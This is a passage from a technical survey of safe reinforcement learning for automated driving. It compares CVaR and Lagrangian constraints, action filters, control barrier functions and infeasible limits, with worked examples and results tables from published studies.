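All these methods limit the average cost. Suppose one policy breaks a rule for 2 steps in every drive, and another breaks it for 200 steps in one drive out of a hundred. Both have an average cost of 2, but if the rule is to keep a safe distance, the long violation is probably far more dangerous.

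Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) tells them apart. It is the average cost over the worst share $\alpha$ of drives:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1} F^{-1}(u)\,du$$

where $F^{-1}(u)$ is the cost that a share $u$ of drives does not exceed. For the two policies, this gives:

| Drives included | 2 steps in every drive | 200 steps in one drive of a hundred |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2 | 2 |
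| Worst half | 2 | 4 |
| Worst tenth | 2 | 20 |
| Worst hundredth | 2 | 200 |

With a limit of 7.5 on the worst tenth, the first policy passes and the second fails. A smaller $\alpha$ makes training more cautious but leaves fewer drives for estimating the cost.

*Saute RL* shows how much the choice matters in practice. It compared training methods on a simulated robot car that drives to a goal past hazards:

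| Method | Average cost | 90% of drives cost at most | 99% of drives cost at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 19.9 | 52 | 68 |
| CPO | 16.8 | 53 | 73 |
| Plain Lagrangian | 16.7 | 51 | 64 |
| PID Lagrangian | 13.7 | 48 | 83 |
| CVaR, worst hundredth | 1.0 | 0 | 39 |
| Sauté | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The PID rule had a lower average cost than the plain Lagrangian method but a higher cost in the worst drives. CVaR training reduced the cost to zero in at least nine drives in ten, but not in the worst ones. The paper's own method, Sauté, adds the remaining safety budget to the policy's observations. It had by far the lowest costs and only slightly less task reward than the plain Lagrangian method.

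### German motorway rules as one constraint

In 2022, Wang and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich combined CVaR with the PID rule to train a policy on the German rules for following distance, abrupt braking and speed. Despite the title of their paper, they did not use CPO. They cut the highD recordings into 2,000 scenarios of 40 seconds each and kept 30% for testing. In each scenario, they removed one recorded vehicle and had the policy drive from that vehicle's starting point to its end point. The other vehicles followed their recorded paths and did not react.

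The cost was 1 at every step in which the car broke any of the three rules, and the limit was 7.5. At 25 steps a second, that allows 0.3 seconds of violation per drive, or somewhat more if the violations come late, because later costs are discounted. Because all the rules share one cost, a car already too close to the vehicle ahead incurs no further cost by speeding. Collisions counted in the reward rather than the constraint. The reward subtracted 20 points for a collision or for leaving the road, and added 50 for reaching the goal.

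Wang and colleagues trained a network to predict the mean and variance of the future cost, and calculated CVaR as if the cost were normally distributed. This is convenient but inaccurate for rare, long violations. For the policy with 200 bad steps in one of every hundred drives, the normal distribution gives a CVaR of 55 for the worst 1% of drives, but the true value is 200.

They compared their method with an older one, worst-case soft actor-critic (WCSAC), which also uses CVaR:

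| Driver | Reached goal | Collided | Left the road | Kept all three rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New method, worst 90% of outcomes | 91.3% | 1.8% | 1.5% | 89% |
| New method, worst 50% | 91.2% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 91% |
| WCSAC, worst 90% | 81.0% | 2.4% | 11.3% | 91% |
| WCSAC, worst 50% | 47.3% | 4.0% | 45.9% | 91% |
| Recorded humans | – | – | – | 42% |
| Policy without constraint | – | – | – | 0% |

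The compliance rates come from a chart in the paper, and the human figure is doubtful. The chart shows that human drivers kept the distance rule in 90% of cases, the braking rule in 99% and the speed rule in 65%, so they must have kept all three in at least 54%. Both the charted figure and this minimum are far below the 89–91% of the constrained policies. The unconstrained policy never satisfied the braking rule, which is unsurprising because its reward had no term for harsh braking.

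The more cautious setting improved compliance by two percentage points, but collisions rose from 1.8% to 3.0%. With 600 test scenarios and two training runs per method, the rise in collisions could be chance. It could also come from testing on recorded traffic, where a car that brakes earlier than the human driver did can be hit from behind by a vehicle that does not react. The constraint made the policy cautious only about breaking rules, and collisions were handled through the reward.

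Another weakness of a limit on total cost is that a policy can have a low total because its drives end early. The WCSAC policies finished training with slightly lower total costs than the new method, but their cost per step was higher. Their drives ended earlier, often because the car had left the road. Designers should therefore check the cost per step or per kilometre as well as the total.

Wang and colleagues also tried a limit of zero, which would forbid any violation, but training did not converge. The update rule may explain why. A yes-or-no cost can't be negative, so the measured excess over a limit of zero can't be negative either. Every violation, including one caused by a random trial action, adds to the running sum of this excess, and nothing reduces it. Training then puts more and more weight on avoiding cost and less on reaching the goal.

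### When the traffic changes

A limit keeps its meaning in new traffic, unlike the break-even weight. Kamran, Simão and colleagues (2022) tested this on merging in *A Modern Perspective on Safe Automated Driving for Different Traffic Dynamics*, varying how many drivers were willing to let the car in and how those drivers cooperated. A reward tuned for safety and efficiency in one kind of traffic did not always give the best behavior in another, even on the same road. Constrained training with a simple reward and cost kept the car safe and efficient without new tuning.

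But the multiplier adjusts only during training. If the traffic gets denser after that, the policy can exceed its limit, because nothing corrects it. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, tested policies at simulated intersections without traffic lights, first in normal traffic and then on left turns in traffic 50% denser. These are the shares of drives that ended in a collision or traffic violation, or in which the car got stuck:

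| Method | Violation, normal | Violation, dense | Stuck, normal | Stuck, dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC without constraint | 21.1% | 35.3% | 3.5% | 3.3% |
| Lagrangian | 12.4% | 23.1% | 13.1% | 9.4% |
| CVaR plus action filter | 4.5% | 7.9% | 3.2% | 5.8% |

In normal traffic, the Lagrangian policy had far fewer violations than the unconstrained one but reached its destination no more often, because it got stuck more. In dense traffic, its violations nearly doubled. The method in the last row trains on the worst quarter of outcomes (CVaR) and also corrects the policy's actions while the car is driving, so the comparison doesn't show how much CVaR alone contributed.

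### A multiplier that depends on the state

Requirements such as the safe distance must hold at every step, and one multiplier is a blunt tool for that. It puts the same price on risk everywhere, so it can make the car timid on an empty road and still be too low just behind a truck. Some methods therefore train a second network that outputs a multiplier $\lambda(s)$ for each state. The penalty in the objective becomes

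$$\mathbb{E}_s\big[\lambda(s)\,(V_C(s) - d)\big]$$

where $V_C(s)$ is the future cost expected from state $s$. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* explains how to read the values, which can be matched to the truck scene:

| Multiplier | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | The car is safe, and the constraint has no effect | An empty road |
| Finite | The car is at the edge of what is safe | 60 m behind the truck at 30 m/s |
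| Above a set threshold, treated as infinite | No policy can satisfy the constraint | Another car cuts in 10 m ahead |

The researchers presented this work in 2023 and posted it online in December 2025. Their cost function depends on the gap and how fast it is closing, and it penalizes any action that takes the car from a safe state to an unsafe one or fails to make an unsafe state safer. By the end of training on a simulated three-lane motorway, the policy failed about half as often as one trained with ordinary PPO. It still hit another vehicle or left the road in 31% of test drives in light traffic and 54% in dense traffic. Letting a conventional planner refine the policy's proposed path reduced these rates to 22% and 35%. All four rates are far too high for a constraint meant to hold at every step.

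Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* why such networks are hard to train. The networks have the same delay as a plain multiplier, plus two further problems. When training raises the multiplier near a hazard, the network also raises it in similar but safe states nearby. Once the policy avoids a hazard, the training data contains few examples of it, and the network can lose what it learned about the danger.

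Their remedy adds a penalty that grows with the square of the violation, so the pressure on the policy rises at once. If $F(s)$ is the violation in a state and $\rho$ is the penalty strength, the effective multiplier in an unsafe state is $\lambda(s) + \rho F(s)$. With a multiplier of 0.5, a strength of 2 and a violation of 0.3, the effective multiplier is 1.1. The network then learns to output 1.1 for that state, as in ordinary supervised learning, instead of having its output raised in small steps.

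On eight robot tasks, this method gave the best overall balance of reward and cost. The multiplier network without the new terms oscillated strongly, and the PID rule was steadier but often earned less reward. The learned multipliers also made physical sense, since they rose around obstacles as the robot went faster and needed more room to brake.

Two details limit what this means for cars. Zhang and colleagues' proof that the method converges assumes that reward and cost depend on the policy in a simple, bowl-shaped way, which neural networks don't guarantee. Even here, the researchers relaxed the limit from zero to 0.1 because the policies would otherwise have been too cautious.

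The driving results for this idea are weaker. In the intersection tests by Li, Yu and colleagues, Feasible Actor-Critic, an earlier method with a multiplier network, had violations in 13.6% of drives in normal traffic, slightly more than the 12.4% with a single multiplier. It also got stuck in 22.1% of drives.

### Long-term and short-term constraints

*Long and Short-Term Constraints Driven Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a simpler compromise with two multipliers. One enforces the usual limit on the expected cost of a whole drive. The other enforces a short-term constraint, for which a separate network predicts whether the car will stay in safe states over the next five steps. Fixed rules define safe states using the speed limit, the time to a possible collision and the car's heading.

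They trained the policy on 20 MetaDrive maps and tested it on 20 new ones, with a cost of 1 for each collision or lane departure:

| Method | Reached destination | Average cost per drive |
|---|---|---|
| PPO without constraint | 71% | 15.25 |
| PPO with one multiplier | 63% | 2.56 |
| Feasible Actor-Critic | 68% | 3.29 |
| Long- and short-term constraints | 91% | 1.31 |

One multiplier made PPO much safer but less successful, while the combination improved both safety and success. The average cost of 1.31 is still above the limit of 1 in MetaDrive's safety benchmark, and the cost varied widely between test groups.

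The short-term check helped least at roundabouts and intersections, where other drivers mattered most. Hu and colleagues report average costs of 0.88 and 0.64 there, compared with 0.60 and 0.46 for a method that uses a fixed penalty. The fixed-penalty method reached its destination less often, partly because it tended to leave the lane to avoid other vehicles. The policy with two constraints waited to give way, and other vehicles ran into it. At MetaDrive's default of ten decisions a second, five steps cover only half a second, in which a car at 80 km/h travels 11 metres. Even braking at 8 m/s², the car needs about 31 metres to stop, so the policy has to recognize some dangers well before they fall within the five steps.

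## Blocking actions that would break a constraint

A policy trained to respect limits can still choose a dangerous action at any step. An action filter blocks or corrects such actions before they reach the car. If the policy chooses from a list of manoeuvres, the filter can remove the forbidden ones. If the policy outputs a number, such as an acceleration, the filter can change it to the nearest allowed value. A more thorough filter checks where an action would lead by using a planner, a conventional program that calculates the car's path over the next few seconds.

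### Removing forbidden choices from a list

Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Invariably Safe Braking Sets*, give their policy a list of 64 actions for city driving. Three lane choices, three directions at the next junction and seven accelerations between −4 and +4 m/s² make 63 combinations. The last action is an emergency manoeuvre. The filter shortens the list before the policy chooses:

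1. It drops actions that make no sense, such as changing into a lane that doesn't exist.
2. A planner calculates the path for each remaining action and adds an emergency ending. The car either brakes fully to a standstill, or accelerates out of the junction and then brakes.
3. The filter keeps an action only if the whole path, including the ending, respects the speed limit and the safe distance. The path must also avoid any part of the junction that another vehicle could occupy at that time.

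If no action passes, the car carries out the emergency ending that the filter already checked for its previous action. In the truck scene, with a column of cars passing on the left, this filter would remove the lane change while the gap in the column is too short. The policy could still choose how to slow down behind the truck.

In tests on recorded urban traffic, the filtered car never caused a collision. Checking lane changes could also help it reach its destination more often than an unfiltered policy.

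### Why the filter belongs in training

A developer could train a policy without a filter and add one afterwards. *Deep Constrained Q-learning* (Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues, 2020) uses a small example to show how this can go wrong. A program chooses between an upper and a lower path. The lower path earns 2 points. The upper path splits into an unsafe branch that earns 3 and a safe branch that earns 1.

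| Method | First choice | Points |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | Upper path | 3, but unsafe |
| Filter added after training | Upper path | 1 |
| Filter used in training | Lower path | 2 |

A program trained without the filter has learned that the upper path is worth 3 points, so it takes that path. The filter then blocks the unsafe branch, leaving only 1 point available.

The remedy is a small change to Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the return $Q(s,a)$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step, the constrained version updates its estimate by

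$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\Big(r_t + \gamma \max_{a \in S(s_{t+1})} Q(s_{t+1},a)\Big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $S(s)$ is the set of actions that the constraints allow in state $s$. Ordinary Q-learning takes the maximum over all actions, which gives the upper path a value of 3. The constrained version takes the maximum over allowed actions only, which gives the upper path a value of 1, so it selects the lower path.

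Learning is also faster because the program doesn't have to estimate the value of forbidden actions. Kalweit and colleagues extended the example to include one to ten tempting but unsafe branches. Constrained Q-learning needed 25% fewer samples than Q-learning with an infinite penalty with one such branch, and up to 90% fewer with ten.

### Three constraints on lane changes

The same researchers then trained a neural-network version to change lanes in SUMO. Every two seconds, the policy chooses whether to stay in its lane, move left or move right. SUMO's own controller handles acceleration and the distance to the vehicle ahead. The reward is highest when the car drives at its desired speed, and three constraints restrict the choice:

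- **Safety.** A simple prediction must show that a lane change leaves enough distance to other vehicles, and the car must stay on the road. Staying in the lane always counts as safe.
- **Keeping right.** The car must move right if, at its desired speed, it would take more than ten seconds to reach the next vehicle both in its own lane and in the lane to the right. It must not move left if its own lane and the left-hand lane are both free for that long.
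- **Comfort.** The car may change lanes at most twice in ten seconds.

The ten-second rule defines when the filter must force the ego vehicle back to the right. Suppose the ego vehicle has passed the truck and a second truck is ahead, also doing 22 m/s. The ego vehicle gains 8 m/s on it, or 80 m in ten seconds, so it has to return if the second truck is more than 80 m away. Safety takes priority over this rule if the two conflict.

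The comfort constraint depends on what the policy will do next, so the filter needs a forecast. A network learns the expected number of lane changes over the next $h$ steps:

$$J_1(s_t,a_t) = j_t, \qquad J_h(s_t,a_t) = j_t + J_{h-1}(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})$$

Here $j_t$ is 1 for a lane change and 0 otherwise, and $a_{t+1}$ is the allowed action that the policy currently prefers in the next state. Five steps cover ten seconds. The forecast needs no discount factor, so a limit of 2 means two lane changes. But a network learns the forecast, so the constraint is only as reliable as that network. An alternative version, which allowed extra lane changes only if they would gain at least 0.25 m/s within ten seconds, led to equivalent behavior.

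### The search for weights

Kalweit and colleagues compared this method with two that use penalties, one in the reward and one in the network's training loss. They tried 50 random sets of weights for each. All these policies kept the safety filter, so the weights only balanced speed against comfort and keeping right. The resulting cars either drove fast and broke many constraints, or drove slowly and broke few.

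For the final comparison, the researchers chose the weights that produced the fewest violations among policies that still changed lanes. They trained each method ten times and tested it in traffic with 20 to 80 vehicles. Only constrained Q-learning met all the constraints at every step, and it also drove fast. The penalty methods' results varied widely between training runs.

A policy filtered only after training did worst, staying in its starting lane in all ten runs. The comfort forecast may be the cause. It may predict frequent lane changes for a policy trained without the limit, so the forecast exceeds two for every lane change and the filter allows only driving straight.

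The comparison is somewhat unfair to the penalty methods. The reward penalty applied whenever the car was outside the rightmost lane, even while it was passing a truck, but the constraint applied only when there was room on the right. The loss-function method, which the paper calls Lagrangian, used fixed weights rather than a multiplier adjusted during training. The experiment shows how hard it is to find good fixed weights, so it provides little evidence about adaptive multipliers.

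The method also worked when trained on recorded driving. A policy trained on about 20,000 steps from highD, including about 5,000 lane changes, did as well in simulated traffic of 20 to 40 vehicles as one trained in simulation. With 50 or more vehicles, the two policies differed more.

### Moving an acceleration to the nearest allowed value

A list of actions is too coarse for smooth speed control. For continuous commands, engineers often use a control barrier function $h$, which is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary. The filter restricts the car's actions so that $h$ never becomes negative.

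For following another vehicle, the simplest choice is the gap $z$ minus a fixed minimum:

$$h = z - z_{\min}$$

The policy controls acceleration, which changes the gap only through the speed. The derivation therefore differentiates $h$ twice:

$$\dot h = v_{\text{lead}} - v_{\text{ego}}, \qquad \ddot h = a_{\text{lead}} - a_{\text{ego}}$$

The filter then requires

$$\ddot h \ge -k_1 h - k_2 \dot h$$

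With equality, this is the equation of a damped spring, which pulls $h$ gradually towards zero. If $k_2^2$ is at least $4k_1$ and the gap is not already closing too fast, $h$ approaches zero without crossing it. Substituting the derivatives gives an upper limit on the car's acceleration:

$$a_{\text{ego}} \le a_{\text{lead}} + k_1 (z - z_{\min}) + k_2 (v_{\text{lead}} - v_{\text{ego}})$$

The filter passes on the policy's command if it is below this limit and otherwise replaces it with the limit.

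Suppose that the truck pulls out 25 m ahead of the ego vehicle. The minimum gap is 5 m and the gains $k_1$ and $k_2$ are 0.2 and 1.0. If the truck holds its speed, the limit is 0 + 0.2 × 20 + 1.0 × (22 − 30) = −4 m/s². The policy asks for +0.5 m/s², so the filter makes the car brake at 4 m/s² instead. If the policy keeps asking for +0.5, the manoeuvre continues like this:

| Time | Gap | Car's speed | Highest allowed acceleration |
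|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 25.0 m | 30.0 m/s | −4.0 m/s² |
| 1 s | 18.7 m | 27.0 m/s | −2.2 m/s² |
| 2 s | 14.6 m | 25.2 m/s | −1.3 m/s² |
| 5 s | 8.8 m | 23.1 m/s | −0.4 m/s² |

The braking is smooth, and a car that approaches from further away brakes more gently. If it holds 30 m/s until the filter acts, it starts braking at a gap of 45 m and never brakes harder than 1.2 m/s². But the car ends up only about 5 m behind the truck, although the safe distance at 22 m/s is 21 m. A fixed minimum gap therefore prevents a collision only if the truck doesn't brake hard, and it does not enforce the safe-distance rule.

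The limit also doesn't account for how hard the car can brake. If the truck brakes at 6 m/s² when the gap is 25 m, the filter requires an acceleration of −6 + 4 − 8 = −10 m/s². A car that can brake at only 6 m/s² can't do this, so the guarantee fails. The car crashes because it needs 75 m to stop and has only 65 m, the 25 m gap plus the truck's 40 m stopping distance. Brakes that reach 8 m/s² also fall short of the required 10 m/s², but they would stop the car in 56 m, so the car can sometimes avoid a collision even when the guarantee fails.

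### A truck that learns to save fuel

Hailemichael and colleagues built this kind of filter into a driver assistance system for a simulated truck of 5 to 10 tonnes. The driver requests an acceleration, and the policy chooses the gear and the torque at the wheels. The reward gives a weight of 0.65 to matching the driver's request and 0.2 to saving fuel. The rest of the weight is for smooth torque, few gear changes and enough power in reserve. The filter converts its acceleration limit into a torque limit, using the truck's mass, the slope, and air and rolling resistance.

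The truck had no collisions during training, even though the policy tried random actions and the simulated driver sometimes requested unsafe ones. In one test, a distracted driver started 350 m behind another vehicle and reacted to the shrinking gap only once it was within 50 m. The truck crashed without assistance but not with the filter, even after only a few training episodes.

With an attentive driver, fuel economy rose by 6.3%, from 6.88 to 7.31 miles per gallon. The comparison system already chose the most economical gear using a complete map of the engine's fuel use, which the policy didn't have. The policy tended to use higher gears, so the saving came from what it had learned about driving and not from the filter, which allowed it to learn this without crashing.

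### Penalties compared with enforced safety

*Platoon-Centric Green Light Optimal Speed Advisory Using Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applies several constraints at once. Ten electric vehicles, some controlled by trained policies and the others by a model of human drivers, pass four sets of traffic lights. A filter takes the acceleration a policy outputs and searches for the closest one that complies with the speed limit, the car's acceleration and braking limits, the following distance and the traffic lights.

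Its barrier for following distance requires a gap of 2 m, plus the distance travelled in 1.8 seconds and the distance needed to brake to the speed of the vehicle ahead, so the gap grows with speed. In the truck scene it comes to 64 m, close to the 60 m given by the safe-distance formula.

For a light that will turn green in $T$ seconds at a distance $D$, the barrier is $D/T - v$, which is positive if the car would arrive after the change. With a gain of 1, the limit becomes

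$$a \le \left(\frac{D}{T} - v\right)\left(1 + \frac{1}{T}\right)$$

If a car is travelling at 13 m/s and is 120 m from a light that will turn green in ten seconds, it would arrive slightly early, so it has to brake at 1.1 m/s² or harder. A similar barrier requires the car to go fast enough to pass before the next red phase, with some time to spare. The filter calculates one solution for the current green phase and one for the next, and uses the one that changes the policy's action less.

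Yang and colleagues compared this filter with a policy that only received penalties for unsafe driving. In a second, disturbed set of tests, the vehicle ahead suddenly braked at 4 m/s², and the controlled cars believed that the red phase would start two seconds later than it did. The policies had not trained under these conditions. Each entry covers five test runs, and the savings are relative to traffic in which every vehicle follows the human model:

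| Share of controlled cars | Traffic | Method | Collisions | Red lights run | Energy saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Normal | Penalties | 6 | 13 | 12.5% |
| 20% | Normal | Filter | 0 | 0 | 22.3% |
| 20% | Disturbed | Penalties | 19 | 17 | 13.2% |
| 20% | Disturbed | Filter | 0 | 0 | 21.8% |
| 80% | Normal | Penalties | 3 | 4 | 17.3% |
| 80% | Normal | Filter | 0 | 0 | 26.5% |
| 80% | Disturbed | Penalties | 11 | 9 | 16.7% |
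| 80% | Disturbed | Filter | 0 | 0 | 26.1% |

The filter prevented every collision and red-light violation, and the cars using it saved more energy than those trained with penalties. They were slightly slower, averaging 10.8 m/s instead of 11.3 m/s when 20% of the cars in normal traffic were controlled, but the whole group took about 123 seconds in both cases.

About five percentage points of the energy saving came from the reward, which also counted the energy used by the vehicles behind. A filtered version that considered only the controlled car's own performance saved 17.0% in the first setting. It also had no collisions or red-light violations, so safety didn't depend on counting the other vehicles' energy use.

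### Simulating the action ahead

A barrier function uses a formula for the present moment to account for future safety, whereas a planner can calculate several seconds of driving ahead and include the limits of the brakes. *Safe Reinforcement Learning-Based Eco-Driving Control for Mixed Traffic Flows With Disturbances* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses such a planner to filter the commands of an electric car with one vehicle ahead of it and a human driver behind.

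The planner searches for a sequence of 50 accelerations, each lasting half a second. At every step, the car must keep a minimum distance, stay within 5 m/s of the speed of the vehicle ahead, and accelerate or brake at no more than 3 m/s². Among the sequences that qualify, the planner chooses one by weighing three goals: keeping the first acceleration close to the policy's output (weight 50), following at the desired distance (weight 1), and avoiding strong acceleration (weight 1). The car carries out the first acceleration, and the planner then repeats the search.

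Measurements and predictions are never exact, so the planner works with slightly tighter limits than the real ones. The margin is large enough that errors up to a fixed size cannot push the car past the real limits.

Without the filter, the policy had 231, 147 and 2,048 collisions with the vehicle ahead in three training runs. With the filter, the car met its constraints throughout training and testing. Safety did not cost energy either:

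| Controller | Average energy use of both cars |
|---|---|
| Planner alone | 1,157 kJ/km |
| Policy alone | 1,040 kJ/km |
| Policy with planner as filter | 1,031 kJ/km |

The filtered policy used 10.9% less energy than the planner alone. The planner copied the speed changes of the vehicle ahead, while the policy had learned to smooth them out.

*Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic* combines a planner with a list of five actions: left, right, faster, slower or no change. The planner calculates where the chosen action would put the car five time steps later. The filter then replaces the action in three situations:

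- If moving left would cause a collision, the car slows down.
- If the car has already merged and the policy wants to move right again, it stays in its lane.
- If the car would remain beside a vehicle that blocks the target lane, it slows down to find another gap.

The researchers tested each version in 400 drives for each level of traffic. All versions in this table also use a Lagrange multiplier:

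| Version | Average cost, heavy traffic | Collisions, heavy | Collisions, medium | Collisions, light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.23 | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Filter | 0.02 | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Filter and improved critic | 0.02 | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

The filter cut the cost by more than 90% but did not clearly reduce collisions. The cost counts predicted collisions, blocked merges and unnecessary moves to the right, the same situations in which the filter intervenes, so a lower cost was almost guaranteed. The collision rates correspond to between one and four crashes in 400 drives, too few to rank the versions.

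The remaining crashes show that this filter does not guarantee safety. One weakness is that it replaces an unsafe action with slowing down, without checking that slowing down is safe. Krasowski's filter avoids this problem by checking the emergency manoeuvre in advance.

### What a guarantee rests on

Each filter proves or predicts safety for a simplified version of the road. The assumptions differ from study to study:

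| Study | Assumption about other vehicles | Other assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Krasowski and colleagues | Their acceleration and braking stay within a known maximum | Crashes that others cause by breaking traffic rules do not count against the car |
| Lu and colleagues | The planner can predict the acceleration of the vehicle ahead | Errors in measurement and prediction stay within fixed bounds |
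| *Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic* | They hold their speed during the check | A simple model without tyre friction describes the car's motion |

The behavior of other drivers is the hardest to guarantee. In the tests by Lu and colleagues, the planner received the real future acceleration of the vehicle ahead, taken from a recording, with an error of at most 0.2 m/s². A car on the road does not have this information. If the vehicle ahead unexpectedly brakes at 6 m/s², the error is 30 times that limit, and the proof no longer applies.

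Yang and colleagues tested sudden braking at 4 m/s², the hardest their own cars could brake. Harder braking would have been a more demanding test. Their red-light result similarly depends on how much time the filter keeps in reserve before the light changes. That reserve can cover an error of two seconds, but a large enough error would exceed it.

Sensing errors can make the filter approve unsafe actions even if its formula is correct. The car-following barrier uses the acceleration of the vehicle ahead. If the sensors miss that the truck is braking at 6 m/s², the filter calculates an acceleration limit of −4 m/s² instead of −10 m/s² and allows the car to brake too weakly.

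Errors in the vehicle model have a similar effect. If the model uses a mass of 5 tonnes for a truck that weighs 10, the filter will predict that a given braking torque slows the truck about twice as fast as it actually does. A filter tuned for dry asphalt will overestimate how quickly the vehicle can slow down on ice. Hailemichael and colleagues left such uncertainties to later work.

### When a filter makes the car timid

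Designers can protect against these errors by assuming the worst case, but then the filter blocks many safe actions. Hailemichael, Ayalew and Ivanco (2024) found in *Optimal control barrier functions for RL based safe powertrain control* that the barrier in the earlier truck controller slowed the truck too much when it approached another vehicle.

The earlier barrier used gains of 0.8 and 2.0. With a minimum gap of 2 m, it makes the truck start braking once its speed exceeds 0.4 times the remaining distance. The 2024 study puts the truck's strongest braking at 2.27 m/s², so the filter can be compared with what the truck can do when it approaches a stationary vehicle:

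| Distance left before the minimum gap | Filter starts braking above | Truck can still stop from |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 4.0 m/s | 6.7 m/s |
| 50 m | 20.0 m/s | 15.1 m/s |

The filter is more cautious than it needs to be at 10 m but not cautious enough at 50 m, where it lets the truck hold 20 m/s even though the truck can no longer stop in time. Following the filter's commands from there would require braking at up to 6.1 m/s². Changing the gains can't fix both faults, because the formula is linear and stopping distance grows with the square of speed.

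The 2024 study therefore derives the barrier from stopping distances. If the truck can stop before it reaches the present position of the vehicle ahead, the highest allowed closing speed is

$$\sqrt{2\,a_{\text{ego}}\,(z - z_{\min})}$$

where $a_{\text{ego}}$ is the truck's strongest braking. At shorter distances, a second and stricter formula takes into account that the vehicle ahead is moving and may brake too. Using a separate formula for each case avoids applying the strict one everywhere.

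The new filter allowed faster approaches, and during training the truck matched the driver's requests better than with the old barrier. It had no crashes and never came closer than 2 m. Fuel economy was 7.6% better than with the conventional controller, compared with 6.3% in the earlier study. This increase may not be due to the filter, because the reward weights and the range of truck masses also differed between the studies.

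The new barrier still assumes that the vehicle ahead brakes only mildly, at no more than 2 m/s². At 20 m/s, the truck needs 88 m to stop. A car ahead that brakes at 6 m/s² from the same speed stops in 33 m, so the truck would have to follow at least 55 m behind to avoid a collision. The filter allows it to follow much more closely. If the designers assumed stronger braking ahead, the filter would be safer, but the truck would again drive more conservatively.

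The policy can also make the car too cautious, as with the car that never changed lanes. Training with the filter helps because the policy learns which plans the filter will allow. Results from Yan and colleagues support this. Their 11 networks, each trained for a particular set of allowed actions, avoided far more collisions in hostile traffic than a single network did.

### When a policy relies on its filter

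A policy trained with the filter may keep proposing bad actions because it never experiences their results. In the cut-in example, the policy could output +0.5 m/s² every time, and the filter would still make the car brake at 4 m/s². If the filter later failed or miscalculated the gap, the car would accelerate towards the truck.

How the program records its experience can contribute to this. In the merging study, the training memory stores the replacement action and its result. The critic therefore gets no data on what the blocked action would have led to, and its estimate for that action can stay too high.

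Yang and colleagues therefore reduce the reward by the squared difference between the requested and filtered accelerations. In the cut-in example, the difference is 4.5 m/s², so the penalty is 20.25 before weighting. They also calculate how the filter's output changes with the policy's request and use this in training, but it can't replace the penalty. While the filter holds the car at a limit of −4 m/s², requests of +0.5 and −1 m/s² lead to the same action, so a small change in the request has no effect on the car. Only the penalty then pushes the policy towards braking without the filter's intervention.

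Krasowski's group subtracts 10 points whenever no ordinary action passes the check and the emergency manoeuvre takes over. The penalty discourages the policy from getting into situations without a safe choice. It doesn't apply to actions that the filter removes, since the policy can't choose those.

An ordinary reward can be enough to keep the policy from relying on the filter if corrections lower that reward. In the first truck study, the filter's braking usually worsened the match with the driver's request. The policy learned to stay mostly within the filter's limits, and by the end of training the corrections were small, infrequent and confined to fast approaches at close range. This suggests that the policy depended little on the filter, though developers could measure this directly by switching the filter off in simulation and counting the collisions.

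## Combining constraints that overlap or conflict

A training method that can keep one constraint may fail with several. There are three possible reasons, and they need different remedies:

| Problem | Example from the truck scene |
|---|---|
| No policy satisfies all the limits, so they are infeasible | The car must cover ten kilometres in 360 seconds on 0.50 litres |
| A good policy exists, but the training updates pull against each other | The car follows the truck too closely at 21 m/s. The distance cost pushes it to slow down, and a minimum-speed cost pushes it to speed up |
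| Two constraints count the same danger twice | One cost applies to a short gap and another to a short time until collision |

A car that brakes earlier can keep its distance from the truck and stay above the minimum speed, so training only has to find that policy. More training cannot solve the ten-kilometre trip, because no policy meets all its constraints.

### Limits that no policy can meet

Each limit on that trip can be met on its own. With the fuel model used earlier, 0.50 litres allows a steady 26 m/s, and the trip takes 385 seconds. Arriving within 360 seconds requires a steady 27.8 m/s and uses 0.53 litres. Varying the speed burns more fuel for the same travel time.

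Lagrange multipliers never converge on such a problem. At 27 m/s, the car takes 370 seconds and burns 0.52 litres. It exceeds both limits, so both multipliers keep rising, as a single multiplier does when its limit is zero. Their ratio then determines the speed. That ratio depends on the units and step sizes, so the designer trades off fuel against time without noticing.

A designer can check whether the limits can all be met together by training a policy without the reward, only to reduce the largest ratio of cost to limit. If the best policy's largest ratio is still above 1, the limits are probably infeasible, although poor training can give the same result.

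Constraints can also be infeasible only in certain situations. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) defines this through the smallest worst violation that any policy could achieve from a state $s$:

$$V^*(s) = \min_{\pi}\, \max_{t}\, h(s_t), \qquad s_0 = s$$

The function $h$ is positive in states that break the constraint and zero or negative in all others. A state is feasible if $V^*(s) \le 0$.

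A car can be in an infeasible state before it breaks any rule. Suppose it is travelling at 30 m/s on a single-lane road, can brake at 6 m/s², and is 70 m from a stationary vehicle. It needs 75 m to stop, so a collision is already unavoidable. In such states, the method ignores reward and minimizes the future violation. Here, full braking would cut the impact speed to about 8 m/s.

*Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) defines feasibility separately for each policy. A state is in a policy's feasible set if following the policy from that state never breaks a constraint. A badly trained policy may have a small feasible set even when a better policy could stay safe, so a violation alone doesn't prove that the constraints are impossible to satisfy.

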